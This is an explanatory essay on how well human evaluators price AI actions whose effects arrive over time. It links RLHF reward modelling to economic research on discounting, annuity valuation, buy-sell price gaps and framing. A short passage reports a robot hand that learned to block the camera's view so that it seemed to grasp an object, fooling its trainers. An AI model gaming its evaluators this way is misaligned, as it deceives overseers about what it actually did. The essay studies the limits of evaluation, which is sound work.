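# How well human evaluators judge AI actions whose effects are spread over time

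## What evaluators must do when effects arrive as a stream

Developers train and check many AI systems using judgements from evaluators, people who rate or compare AI behaviour. The effects of that behaviour often arrive over months or years. A change to a program might save a company a little money every month, or a style of tutoring might leave a student slightly less able to work alone after each session. The evaluator still has to give one verdict, usually straight away. How well people do this is partly a question about AI training and partly an older question in economics and psychology about how people value things that come in instalments.

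### How a human judgement becomes a training signal

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps. First, people give feedback on samples of the system's output. Engineers then fit a reward model, a second model that predicts these judgements and scores any output. Finally, they train the AI system to produce outputs that score well on the reward model. In practice, developers repeat these steps several times.

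In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for later work, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. For each pair, they picked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. Answers took three to five seconds on average, and each task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. Each clip shows a segment of a trajectory, the full record of an agent's states and actions in one run.

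With language models, evaluators compare written answers instead of clips. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual interface, in which the evaluator sees two answers to the same prompt and rates them on a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce even the eight-point ratings to a win or loss before training. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside training on tasks with checkable answers, and AI judges supply much of the feedback because they cost far less. People still compare outputs, both for training and to check finished models, for example on public ranking sites where visitors choose between two answers.

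This process preserves very little of the evaluator's reasoning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so adding the same constant to every score fits the data equally well. They also note that many RLHF methods treat each prompt independently and assign one reward to each response. No later reward corrects that score. If a response has consequences over the next 20 years, they affect this kind of training only through the evaluator's judgment of them at the time.

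### What a stream is worth today

A lump sum is a gain or loss that arrives all at once. A stream is a series of gains or losses spread over time, such as $100 a month. A stock is a quantity that exists at a moment, such as the number of unresolved defects in a program, and a flow is a rate that changes a stock, such as new defects per week. Small flows can gradually deplete a stock that nobody is monitoring. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study in which cancer specialists who used AI were more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. A satisfaction rating at the end of any one working day would probably have reflected the productivity gain but not the loss of expertise.

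To compare a stream with a lump sum, someone has to express both as amounts on the same date. Economists do this with a discount rate, the rate at which they mark down a later amount against an earlier one. At a rate of r per period, a payment x_t that arrives after t periods is worth x_t / (1+r)^t today. The present value of the stream is the sum of these terms:

PV = Σ x_t / (1 + r)^t

Reinforcement learning uses the same idea in different notation. Its standard objective multiplies the reward at each step t by γ^t and adds up the results. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and corresponds to 1/(1+r).

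Suppose an AI agent handles purchasing for a small company and can take one of two actions. Action A saves $12,000 at once. Action B saves $100 a month for 20 years, or 240 months.

| Monthly discount rate | Present value of B | Better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $24,000 | B |
| 0.25% (about 3% a year) | about $18,030 | B |
| 0.66% (about 8% a year) | about $12,000 | neither |
| 1% (about 12% a year) | about $9,080 | A |

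Discounted at 0.25% a month, the first payment is worth $99.75 today and the last about $55, and B overtakes A with the 143rd payment, almost twelve years in. The two actions are worth the same only at a rate near 8% a year. Few people could work this out in their heads, and an evaluator with many comparisons to make is unlikely to use a spreadsheet.

### Impatience or a mistake

Suppose an evaluator prefers A. They may discount the future by more than 8% a year. Or they may accept a discount rate of 3% but have guessed that $100 a month for 20 years comes to about $10,000. Both kinds of evaluator produce the same training label, so we can't tell them apart from the choice alone.

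*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) separates impatience from miscalculation. People in the study valued delayed payments, such as "$50 in 12 months", and "atemporal mirrors" of them, such as $50 that shrinks by 4% twelve times and is then paid immediately. A mirror involves no waiting, so impatience should not affect how people value it, and it has a correct price, in this case $30.64. People still undervalued mirrors that shrank a few times and overvalued those that shrank many times, a pattern that economists usually attribute to a peculiar kind of impatience. The yearly impatience implied by people's choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of real delay, and by 4.8 points, 86% as much, in the equivalent mirrors.

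This is good evidence that difficulty with arithmetic can look like a time preference, but it doesn't show that everyone who prefers A has made an error. The experiment explains why measured impatience changes with the length of the delay, but it explains much less about how patient people are overall. The delayed payments were hypothetical single sums, not streams. The errors also ran in both directions, so in a stream of 240 payments, undervaluing the early payments and overvaluing the late ones could partly offset each other.

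Uncertainty about the future can also look like impatience. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) models people who are perfectly patient but whose forecasts are noisy. A sensible person shades a noisy forecast towards a prior guess, and shades it more when the noise is greater. If the prior guess is zero with variance σ², and the forecast of an event t periods away has noise of variance σ_t², the average estimate is σ² / (σ² + σ_t²) times the true value. When the noise variance grows in proportion to t, that fraction takes the form 1/(1 + αt), which an observer could easily mistake for a discount function. An evaluator who halves the agent's projection for year 15 may therefore be patient, and may be right to halve it.

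A company that can borrow at 3% has no reason to prefer A, even if it badly wants cash now, because it could take B, borrow about $18,000 against the savings and have more cash today than A provides. This argument fails when borrowing is expensive, and for effects that nobody can borrow or lend, such as a user's lost skill.

### When a judgement counts as a misvaluation

A judgement counts as a misvaluation only if it conflicts with the evaluator's other judgements of the stream, with a stated standard of value, or with the evaluator's own view once informed. An onlooker's disagreement is not enough. These three tests require different evidence and can give different answers.

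Checking for contradictions is the test that assumes the least. Someone who prefers $12,000 to $100 a month, and a little later prefers $100 a month to $15,000, has made a mistake, because no discount rate makes both choices right. The test needs at least two judgements of the same stream, made in conditions that give the person no good reason to change their mind. Economists apply it to annuities, contracts that pay a fixed amount at regular intervals, by comparing the prices at which people would buy and sell them. Enke and colleagues repeated some questions, and in 60% of the repeats people gave a different answer. The amounts on their answer lists were $2 apart, so some of these inconsistencies may have been small. A contradiction also doesn't show which answer was wrong, and the test misses evaluators who make the same error every time.

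A stated standard such as present value can be used to show that a single judgement is wrong and by how much. This requires the size and timing of every payment, a discount rate, and an argument for why that rate applies to this evaluator. The researchers in the mirror experiment had all of this because they set the rate of shrinkage themselves. Elsewhere the rate is easier to dispute, and the verdict can depend on it, since choosing A is an error at 3% but correct at 10%. In AI evaluation, there is also the question of whose rate should count, because a contractor judges on behalf of a developer and ultimately the system's users. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters follow their instructions or their own values. If the instructions specify a rate of 3%, a rater who applies a personal rate of 10% has misvalued the stream by that standard, even if 10% honestly reflects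 how patient they are.

Using the evaluator's own informed view as the standard avoids imposing a discount rate from outside. It requires the same person to judge before and after receiving accurate information that doesn't pressure them, and some reason to think the information caused any change. Enke and Graeber (2021), in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, found that uncertainty about one's own valuation helps explain why people often look very impatient. People who worried about making mistakes were also twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. They may have recognised an error and corrected it, or they may simply have followed advice because they were unsure, in which case advice to be less patient would have worked as well.

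*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a small study, collects this kind of before-and-after evidence for AI outputs. Eight people rated their chatbot conversations immediately, and again when a related email suggested that they might have acted on the answer. The study obtained both ratings for 71 conversations, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Trust was the only measured quality that showed a statistically significant shift (p = 0.045). One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy before a colleague explained that the policy no longer existed. The researchers rightly do not treat the later rating as the correct one. Two days is a short time, most of the conversations were about homework, and a later rating can reflect bad luck as well as better knowledge.

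The last case is a person who always picks A, understands the arithmetic, and still picks A after someone explains compound interest. This person fails only the stated 3% standard, so whether they have misvalued anything depends entirely on how strong the case for 3% is.

### The steps at which a verdict can go wrong

To judge action B, an evaluator has to forecast the monthly savings, weight them by when they arrive and add them up. An evaluator who judges after watching the effects unfold also has to remember them.

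Evaluators can forecast only from what they notice, and people evaluating AI have missed serious problems. Casper and colleagues describe a robot hand whose trainers judged it from flat images. It learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of reaching for the object, because the trainers could not tell the difference. They also cite evaluators who missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries despite having unlimited time, and programmers who overlooked security holes that AI assistants had introduced. A security hole may do harm only later, if at all, and an evaluator who has not noticed it cannot include that harm in a forecast.

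Evaluators can get the total wrong even when they can see every number. If new defects fall from ten a week to six while engineers fix five a week, a chart of new defects looks like progress, but the backlog is still growing.

Reward models are usually fitted without weighting rewards by time. Christiano and colleagues sum the predicted reward over each clip without discounting, and they say in a footnote that this could amount to treating the evaluator as indifferent to when things happen. This hardly matters over two seconds, but over 20 years it can determine the choice between A and B.

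As for memory, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) points out that the simple sum assumes people assess each step independently and then perform "an accurate unweighted sum". The paper contrasts this with the peak-end rule from psychology, which holds that the most intense moments of an episode and its ending dominate the overall judgement. In the paper's experiment, the videos looped without a time limit so that participants could watch every part again, but evaluators cannot replay a year of consequences in this way.

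Errors at different steps can also cancel. An evaluator who wrongly expects savings of $150 a month and discounts them at 1% a month values B at about $13,600 and prefers it to A. An evaluator who correctly expects $100 a month and discounts it at 0.25% also prefers B. The right verdict is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning, and a wrong one does not show which step failed.

Most of the evidence on the middle steps, adding and weighting, comes from experiments outside AI on pensions, delayed payments, and stocks and flows. AI researchers have done some testing of how people judge segments. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that the states in which a segment starts and ends influence people's preferences independently of the reward summed along the way. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) instead uses the peak-end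 rule from psychology to motivate a hypothesis about how people value an agent's behaviour in the run-up to correcting it. Applying a result about pension savers to people who rate AI systems is an inference, and it could be wrong in either direction. Raters have written instructions and plenty of practice, but they have less at stake than someone choosing a pension. As Casper and colleagues note, they are also often paid per example, which gives them a reason to hurry.

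## Putting one price on a stream of payments

Some pension schemes let new retirees choose between a lump sum and a monthly income for life. This is much like the evaluator's problem of comparing actions A and B, except that nobody knows how many payments will arrive. Economists have studied the retiree's choice since the 1960s, and their experiments provide some of the most direct evidence on how well people can price a stream of payments.

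### The annuity puzzle

In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari argued that retirees should put all their wealth into annuities if they do not want to leave bequests, they discount the future at a constant rate and insurers charge a fair price. His argument relies on pooling. Suppose 100 people of the same age each put $1,000 into a fund that earns 3% a year, and five of them die during the year. The 95 survivors share $103,000, or about $1,084 each, whereas a savings account would have given them $1,030. Those who died lose their money, but they could no longer have used it and did not want to leave it to anyone. An annuity repeats this pooling every year and pays an income for as long as the person lives. Later economists reached the same conclusion from weaker assumptions.

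Few people choose to buy annuities, which economists call the annuity puzzle. Economists have proposed many sensible reasons: retirees may want to leave money to their children or keep cash for medical bills, couples can share the risk of living a long time, and a public pension already gives many people some income for life. The best share of wealth to put into annuities ranges from nothing to everything, depending on which of these reasons a model includes, so low sales are poor evidence that anyone has made a mistake.

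In *Cognitive Constraints on Valuing Annuities*, Brown, Kapteyn and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by looking for contradictions between people's valuations. They had some reason to doubt those valuations, because earlier research had found that public employees in Oregon became more likely to take part of their pension in cash when the income they gave up for it was worth more.

### Four ways to ask for the same price

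Brown and colleagues surveyed 2,112 US adults online in 2011. They asked about Social Security, the US public pension, because most Americans know that it pays until death. In each question, people weighed a $100 change in the monthly benefit against a lump sum. After each answer, the survey raised or lowered the lump sum until it had narrowed the person's price to a small range. The lump sum was always due in the future, either at the age when the person expected to start claiming or, for those already retired, a year later, so a desire for immediate cash did not affect the answers.

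The researchers asked for the price in four ways. For someone expecting $1,400 a month, and with a lump sum of $20,000, the choices would be these:

| Form | One option | The other option | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell part of the benefit | $1,300 a month, and receive $20,000 | $1,400 a month | $13,750 |
| Sell an increase | $1,400 a month, and receive $20,000 | $1,500 a month | $12,500 |
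| Buy an increase | $1,500 a month, and pay $20,000 | $1,400 a month | $3,000 |
| Buy off a cut | $1,400 a month, and pay $20,000 | $1,300 a month | $3,000 |

Every row is a trade between $100 a month and the same lump sum. A person who switches options at $14,000 in one row should switch at about the same amount in the others, because $100 more or less makes little difference to someone who gets $1,400. But the median selling price is more than four times the median buying price.

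For the median respondent, the actuarial value of the stream (its present value adjusted for the chance of dying) was $16,855 at 3% interest. The median selling price was about 18% below that, and the median buying price was 82% below. One respondent in twenty would pay no more than $1,500, which the extra benefit would repay in 15 months. More than 6% refused to sell for less than $200,000, although that sum would yield $100 a month forever at 0.6% annual interest. Respondents' health and expected lifespan did not explain these extremes.

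People often ask more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. It could explain the gap between selling part of the benefit and buying an increase, because in both forms the respondent can choose to keep the present benefit. But the gap was almost as large in the other two forms, where nobody can keep things as they are, since someone selling an increase gains either way and someone buying off a cut loses either way. Attachment to the present $1,400 would instead lower the selling price, because people would readily take cash in place of a rise to $1,500, and raise the buying price, because they would pay a lot to avoid falling to $1,300. The common tendency to discount future gains more steeply than future losses would have the same effect.

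### Caution and ability

The selling and buying prices were also negatively correlated, at −0.11 in the forms that include the present benefit and −0.15 in the forms that do not. If people differed only in how much they valued lifelong income, the correlation would be positive, because those who asked the most for it would also offer the most. Brown and colleagues suggest that people who can't tell what a stream is worth protect themselves by trading only when the price looks like a bargain.

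A small model shows what this implies. Let v be the logarithm of a person's value for the stream and m a safety margin, so that the person sells at v + m and buys at v − m. Across people,

Cov(v + m, v − m) = Var(v) − Var(m)

The correlation is negative only if people differ more in their margins than in their values. Independent random errors would pull it towards zero but could not make it negative. On this reading, people's prices differ more because of caution than because of how much they want the income.

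The explanation fits less well when refusing an offer doesn't let people keep what they have. Someone who declines to make a one-off payment to avoid a cut still sees their benefit fall by $100 a month. Respondents seem to have treated whichever option included the one-off payment as the deal to be wary of.

The researchers measured each person's gap as the absolute difference between the natural logarithms of the two prices. The median gap was 2.30, meaning one price was ten times the other. Four people in five asked more than they would pay. The gap was smaller among people who did well on a number-series test, in which they filled in the missing terms of sequences. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a gap 0.31 smaller, which corresponds to a price ratio about 27% lower. This estimate controls for education and financial literacy, both of which also predicted smaller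 gaps. These are correlations, but they are what one would expect if the gap comes from difficulty in pricing the stream rather than from a preference for cash, which has no obvious connection with completing number sequences.

Irrelevant details also affected the prices. The first lump sum respondents saw was chosen at random from $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and a 10% higher starting figure raised the selling price by about 3.7%. The effect was close to one for one among the fifth of respondents with the lowest scores on an index of ability, and there was no clear effect among the top fifth. The order of the questions, however, affected high scorers as much as low scorers. People who had just priced a larger cut in benefits asked about twice as much for the $100 as people who priced the $100 first. A similar error is plausible in AI evaluation, since evaluators who rate many examples in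 a row have usually just rated another one, but this survey can't establish that it occurs.

On average, the prices still rose one for one with the actuarial value of the stream, which varied with age and sex. But statistical models explained only 5 to 6% of the variation in prices between people. The researchers found no sign that people were weighing the insurance an annuity provides, and suspect that many considered a simpler question, such as how long it would take to break even.

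### Advising someone else

Brown, Kapteyn and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Impediments to Valuing Annuities*, tested what makes the gap wider or narrower. They had 4,060 US adults advise a fictional retiree. In the basic version, Mr Jones is a single 60-year-old with no children who will retire at 65 with $100,000 in savings. His doctors say he will almost certainly live to 75 but not beyond 85. Each respondent advised him on selling a $100 increase in his monthly benefit and on paying to avoid a $100 cut.

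An evaluator is in a similar position to the adviser, who judges on someone else's behalf, has no money at stake and knows only what the description contains. Selling an increase resembles comparing an AI action that brings in $12,000 at once with one that brings in $100 a month. Paying to avoid a cut resembles comparing a one-off cost with a gradual loss.

The median selling price was $16,250 and the median buying price $4,750, against a fair value of roughly $15,000. If Mr Jones lives to 80 and collects 180 payments, the selling price implies a discount rate of about 1.4% a year and the buying price about 28%. The description gives no reason for his discount rate to differ between the two questions. His first ten years of payments, which he is almost certain to receive, total $12,000, more than twice the median buying price.

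If evaluators behave like these advisers, they will price gradual gains roughly correctly but underestimate gradual losses. For example, an AI agent that spends $6,000 to stop a loss of $100 a month recovers the money in five years, but the median adviser would have told it not to pay. This prediction is based on pension advice, and nobody in either experiment rated an AI system. The advisers were also not trained raters. They received $10 for a survey that took 14 minutes on average, and they were not given a discount rate.

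Only about 10% of respondents gave the same buying and selling price. About 63% set the selling price higher, and 27% set the buying price higher. The survey sorted prices into 32 ranges and counted two prices in the same range as equal. Even so, only 40% of people gave two prices within a factor of 2.7 of each other.

Someone whose buying price for a stream is higher than their selling price could lose money repeatedly if they acted on both, because a trader could keep selling them the stream at the higher price and buying it back at the lower one. Someone whose selling price is higher only misses some good deals, so a wide gap in that direction may come from a sensible rule of avoiding trades one does not understand, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. An evaluator can follow that rule only if the interface lets them refuse to choose, as it did for the contractors who compared video clips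 for Christiano and colleagues. If the evaluator has to pick a winner, the same caution makes the verdict depend on which way round the comparison is posed.

The researchers made the problem harder for two-thirds of the respondents. Some read that Mr Jones had an 80% chance of being alive at 70, 50% at 80, 20% at 90 and 10% at 95. Others read irrelevant details about how he had qualified for Social Security. On average, the added complexity widened the ratio between the two prices by 14%, with no detectable difference between the effects of the two versions. The result is somewhat fragile, since it was only marginally significant in seven of 18 alternative analyses and not significant in two others.

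Before giving their advice, half of the respondents also read a message from a financial adviser to a different fictional retiree. The adviser explains that people who spend their savings slowly may die before enjoying the money, and people who spend quickly may run out. The adviser recommends neither course. Respondents earned $1 for each of two questions about the message that they answered correctly. The message was meant to get them to think about how Mr Jones would otherwise make his savings last, rather than judge the annuity in isolation.

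The message slightly reduced the average gap, by 0.141 on the logarithmic scale (from 2.21 to about 2.07), so a typical ratio of about nine to one became about eight to one. Almost all of the change came from the buying price, which rose by 14%. This result was more robust than the one on complexity, and stayed significant at the 5% level in all but one of the alternative analyses. The researchers roughly extrapolate that a message would have to be about eight times as powerful to make the average selling and buying prices equal.

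Ability mattered much more than either treatment. Each additional standard deviation on an index of reasoning and financial knowledge was associated with a gap 0.79 smaller. On those figures, a person one standard deviation above average would still give prices that differed about fourfold. A developer who recruits able evaluators could expect more consistent prices, but some inconsistency would probably remain.

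### Low prices and inconsistent prices

Several ordinary motives could make lifelong income worth less to a person than its actuarial value. Most of them should lower the selling and buying prices together, so although they may help explain the annuity puzzle, they can't explain why one person gives two very different prices.

For example, a parent who wants to leave money to their children has a reason to prefer cash to an income that stops at death, whether the parent is selling or buying that income. The gap also appeared when people advised Mr Jones, who has no children.

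Distrust of the payer works in much the same way. People who expect Congress to cut Social Security should accept less to give up part of their benefit and also pay less to increase it. In one version of the selling question in the 2017 study, Brown and colleagues told people to assume every payment was certain. This should have raised the price if distrust had been holding it down, but the price was 10% lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers suspect that the reassurance reminded people of the risk.

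A shortage of cash is a more serious objection, because it could in principle make the two prices differ. A person without $10,000 can't pay $10,000 for a stream but can still demand it when selling. The 2017 survey asked whether people could find the money. About 82% said they could raise the smallest sum they had declined to pay, and half of the rest said they would have declined even if they had the money. That leaves 9% for whom a shortage of cash could be the reason. The gap remained clear among people who had enough money. A shortage of cash would also produce the wrong correlation between the two prices, since someone desperate for money should accept a low price when selling as well as offer a low price when buying. People's own bank balances also should not matter when they advise Mr Jones, who has $100,000.

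The pension choices in both experiments were hypothetical, and people may think less carefully when nothing depends on the answer. But carelessness alone would put the buying price above the selling price about as often as below it. In the 2017 study, 80% of people erred in the same direction, so they were evidently reading the questions. Swapping the order of the two options made no difference on average, and the two kinds of selling price, which people gave at least two weeks apart, correlated at 0.31. Brown and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people bought and sold lottery tickets with real payoffs. It found a similar gap that measurement error did not explain, though a lottery ticket is not a stream of payments.

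Real stakes might still shrink the gap, since someone with a pension to lose could use a calculator or pay for advice. The researchers knew of no real market in which the same person states both a buying and a selling price for an annuity, so nobody could check this. Field studies usually record one choice at one price, which can show how steeply people appear to discount a stream but not whether the same people would give inconsistent prices.

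### Choices with real money

In the early 1990s the US armed forces had to shrink from about 1.9 million active personnel to 1.5 million. They offered mid-career members who left a choice between a lump sum and an annuity. Pleeter and Warner (2001) studied the choices of more than 65,000 of them in *The Personal Discount Rate*, and Horowitz, Tate and Warner (2017) set out the terms in *Discount Rate Analysis for Blended Retirement System Lump Sum Payments*. An enlisted member at pay grade E-5 with nine years' service could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for 18 years, almost $67,000 in total. The two options had the same present value only at a discount rate of 18.9%. About 95% of this group took the lump sum, as did more than 90% of all the enlisted personnel who left and about half of the officers. Their choices saved taxpayers $1.7 billion.

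These people's discount rates are harder to estimate. Each choice shows only whether a person's rate was above or below the rate at which the options break even. The break-even rates in the examples that Horowitz and colleagues list are all between 17.5% and 19.8% before tax. If nine people in ten have rates above the break-even rate, the data contain little information about how far above it they are, so the estimate depends on the assumed spread of rates in the population. Pleeter and Warner's average for enlisted personnel was 35.4% under one assumption and 53.6% under another. For officers, the averages were 10.4% and 18.7%.

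The choice had the same form as selling an increase, because both options were new money. Brown and colleagues' respondents put a high price on a stream in that form, so wariness of the lump sum can't explain why so many service members took it. A need for cash might explain it, because the programme began suddenly, during a recession, and people were losing their jobs as they chose.

Simon, Warner and Pleeter (2015), in *Discounting, Cognition, and Financial Awareness*, studied a later choice made in calmer conditions. Service members in their fifteenth year could choose $30,000 in cash or a more generous pension, and neither option required them to leave. The estimated discount rates were about 7% for enlisted personnel and between 2% and 4.3% for officers. These rates are net of inflation, whereas the severance rates include about three percentage points of it, and people who stay for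 15 years may be unusually patient. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that a measured discount rate depends heavily on the circumstances of the choice. Horowitz and colleagues suspect that even the lower estimates are too high. A third of the enlisted personnel in the later study were paying into a voluntary savings plan that returned 3 to 5% a year after inflation, which makes little sense for someone who discounts at 7%.

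A high personal discount rate matters for AI evaluation only if evaluators also apply it when they judge for other people. Neither military study shows whether people's own need for cash affects the judgements they make for others.

The severance study also found that people discounted small sums more steeply than large ones. Enlisted personnel received smaller payments than officers, and Pleeter and Warner calculated that this explained about half of the difference between the two groups' estimated discount rates. Action B saves $24,000 in total but only $100 a month, so an evaluator who thinks about each month separately might discount the savings more steeply than one who thinks about the total.

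### Dividing a delay

How an evaluator divides up time may also matter. With a constant discount rate it shouldn't, because discounting a payment over three successive eight-month periods gives the same result as discounting it once over 24 months. But Read (2001) found in three experiments, reported in *Is Time-Discounting Hyperbolic or Subadditive?*, that people discount more in total when the delay is divided, which he called subadditive discounting.

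In an invented example, someone would accept $80 now in place of $100 in 24 months. When asked about the same wait in three eight-month steps, the person takes 10% off at each step, which reduces the $100 to about $73. The $7 difference comes entirely from dividing the wait. Read found no sign that people became more patient as the payments moved further into the future. The declining impatience that economists had inferred may therefore be partly an effect of comparing short intervals with long ones. In their mirror experiments, Enke and colleagues traced much of the same pattern to the difficulty of the arithmetic, which also casts doubt on the usual explanation.

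Two evaluators with identical preferences could then disagree about action B without either making an obvious mistake. One estimates directly what the savings in year 20 are worth today. The other works back from year 20, taking a little off for each year, and arrives at a lower figure.

Read and Roelofsma's *Subadditive versus hyperbolic discounting* found the same effect when people stated the amount that would make two payments equally attractive, instead of choosing between them. Scholten and Read's *Interval effects* (2004) found that the pattern reverses when the intervals are short, so that the discount rate rises with the length of the interval before it starts to fall. Dividing a delay into short enough pieces could therefore make people discount less in total. Read's experiments used single delayed payments, so they don't show what happens with 240 of them. An evaluator who assesses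 action B month by month could end up with a figure that is too low or too high, and finding out which requires testing evaluators on streams.

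## The same money shown as a lump sum or as monthly income

The people who advised Mr Jones had to say how much cash a stream of payments was worth. Other experiments keep the money the same and change only how it is described. A retiree who can exchange $100,000 for about $500 a month for life should be roughly as content with one as with the other. If people react differently to the two descriptions, an evaluator's verdict may depend on whether a report gives the effect of an AI's action as a total or as a rate.

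### An illusion of wealth, and its reversal

Goldstein, Hershfield and Benartzi (2016), in *The Illusion of Wealth and its Reversal*, asked people how adequate various amounts would be for retirement, on a seven-point scale from "totally inadequate" to "totally adequate". In the first experiment, 310 adults recruited online rated seven amounts each. Half saw lump sums from $25,000 to $1.6 million. The others saw the monthly income that each sum would buy at age 68, from $160 to $10,217. The researchers dropped 32 people whose ratings did not rise with the amount. Among the rest, sums below about $200,000 looked more adequate as lump sums, which the researchers call the illusion of wealth, and larger sums looked more adequate as monthly income.

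People who rate seven amounts in a row may spread their answers across the scale whatever they think of the amounts. In the second experiment, each of 960 people aged 45 to 64 therefore rated only one. The monthly figure was always the lump sum divided by 200, which was close to the prices insurers were quoting and kept both numbers round. The lines that the researchers fitted to the answers imply these average ratings:

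| Lump sum | Monthly income | Rating as a lump sum | Rating as income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $500 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| $200,000 | $1,000 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| $1,000,000 | $5,000 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| $2,000,000 | $10,000 | 5.6 | 6.4 |

Doubling the money adds about 1.1 points to the rating of an income but only 0.8 to the rating of a lump sum. The two ratings are equal at roughly $490,000, or $2,450 a month, and the income is rated higher above that.

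A third experiment used the same amounts but asked about saving. Its 959 participants, aged 45 to 65, imagined that their current saving rate would leave them with one of the amounts at 65, and said on a five-point scale whether they would save more or less. At $100,000, people who saw the monthly figure scored about a quarter of a point higher on wanting to save more than people who saw the lump sum. This time the order flipped at about $1.25 million. The participants were similar and the lump sums were converted to monthly income at the same rate as before, so the flip point seems to depend on the question as well as on the money.

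### Why ratings of income are more sensitive

Goldstein and colleagues based their prediction on decision by sampling, a theory that people judge an amount by where it ranks among similar amounts they remember. Under this theory, people compare a monthly income with other monthly incomes, and a lump sum with other people's wealth.

Suppose someone remembers five monthly incomes ($1,500, $2,500, $3,500, $5,000 and $8,000) and five fortunes ($5,000, $50,000, $150,000, $500,000 and $3 million). Raising an income from $500 to $10,000 moves it from below all five remembered incomes to above all five. The equivalent increase in a lump sum, from $100,000 to $2 million, moves it from above two of the fortunes to above four. The numbers are invented, but they reflect the fact that incomes lie closer together than fortunes do, so the same proportional increase moves an income past more of the remembered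 amounts.

The researchers describe the resulting judgement with a simple equation, in which W is the lump sum or its equivalent, V is how adequate it seems, and k measures sensitivity:

V = c + k ln W

If income has the larger k, the two lines must cross somewhere. Writing L for the lump sum and M for monthly income, they cross where

ln W* = (c_L − c_M) / (k_M − k_L)

In the second experiment this is 6.68 / 0.51, or about 13.1, which gives the $490,000. Because the lines cross at a shallow angle, small changes move the flip point a lot. If insurers charged 10% more for each dollar of monthly income, every lump sum would buy less income, and the flip point would rise by more than a third, to about $660,000.

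Other explanations are also possible. Monthly amounts are easy to compare with rent and bills. *Motivated saving* (Smyrnis, Bateman and colleagues, 2021) suggests that people see $500 a month as a loss because it is less than they now spend, and $10,000 a month as a gain because it is more, whereas a lump sum has no such obvious reference point.

McGowan, Lunn and Robertson (2018), in *The framing of options for retirement*, suggest a more modest explanation, that people may find large lump sums harder to evaluate. Unsure raters tend to give middling answers, which would flatten the line for lump sums even if nobody thought $100,000 was worth more than $500 a month. If so, the lines should cross near the middle of the scale, and in the second experiment they do, at 4.0 out of 7. The saving experiment gives weaker support, because the lines cross at about 3.5 on a scale whose middle is 3.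 But most people think they should save more, so an unsure person might not choose the midpoint there.

Which ratings to trust depends on which explanation is right. If people rank lump sums and monthly incomes against different memories, the two formats produce conflicting judgements and neither is obviously correct. If lump sums are harder to judge than monthly incomes, the ratings of monthly income reflect a better understanding of the money's value.

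### Spending or investing

How money is described can also change what people think it is for. Brown, Kling and colleagues (2008), in *Why Don't People Insure Late Life Consumption?*, surveyed 1,342 people over 50 online. Each question described the financial decisions of two fictitious people, and respondents judged who had "made the better choice." Evaluators make a similar judgment when they compare two outputs.

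Half of the respondents read about the products in a consumption frame, which described how much each person could spend every month and until what age. The other half read about the same products in an investment frame, which described the $100,000 invested, its earnings and what happened to the account. Both groups learned that the options had the same actuarial value. The table shows how many respondents preferred a life annuity of $650 a month to each alternative when any money left at death went to charity.

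| Alternative | Consumption frame | Investment frame |
|---|---|---|
| Savings account paying 4% | 72% | 21% |
| $650 a month for 20 years | 77% | 48% |
| $500 a month for 35 years | 76% | 40% |
| $400 a month forever | 71% | 27% |

The majority verdict changed on every pair. When the remaining money went to the fictitious person's children, fewer people favored the annuity in both frames, but the differences between the frames stayed about the same size.

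Brown, Kling and colleagues argue that each frame draws attention to a different danger. Someone thinking about spending worries about running out of money at 95, which an annuity prevents. Someone thinking about investment worries about handing over $100,000 and dying the next year. When the annuity guaranteed repayment of the original $100,000, 47% of people in the investment frame preferred it to the savings account, even though this version paid only $625 a month.

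Only the investment frame mentioned the $100,000, so seeing a large lump sum might have caused the reversal. A follow-up in *Framing Lifetime Income* (Brown, Kling and colleagues, 2013) added the price to the consumption frame. Support for the annuity over the savings account was 68%, not statistically different from the original 72%, so mentioning the $100,000 explains little of the difference between the frames.

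It is less clear that one group made a mistake. The investment frame stated that the annuity would be worth nothing at the end, and it drew attention to people's access to their savings. Both are real concerns about an annuity, and some respondents may have judged it differently because they noticed a fact that the other description did not emphasize.

McGowan and colleagues changed less of the wording. They asked half of 100 Dublin adults to imagine retiring with a lump sum and to name the smallest monthly income they would take instead. The other half started with a monthly income and named the smallest lump sum they would accept. People seem to have favoured whichever they started with. The group that started with the lump sum demanded a yearly income higher by 1.19% of the fund, or about €300 a month on a pension of €300,000. At an annuity rate of 4%, roughly the market rate in Ireland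 at the time, 17% of this group's answers implied that they would take the annuity, compared with 39% in the other group.

Participants then learned how a retirement fund runs down and tried a calculator that linked lump sums, monthly withdrawals and how many years the money would last. Seventy-two of them revised their answers, but the difference between the groups remained. A good calculator might not remove this kind of difference between evaluators of AI actions either.

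In the second Irish experiment, 180 adults made six direct choices each between a lump sum and an income. They chose the income 36% of the time if they had started with the lump sum and 44% if they had started with the income. Adjusted for how long people expected to live, this difference was equivalent to about 1.75 percentage points on the annuity rate. A third group started with neither option and tended to choose whichever one was on the left of the screen. That bias was as strong as the framing effect, and attachment to a starting point can't explain it.

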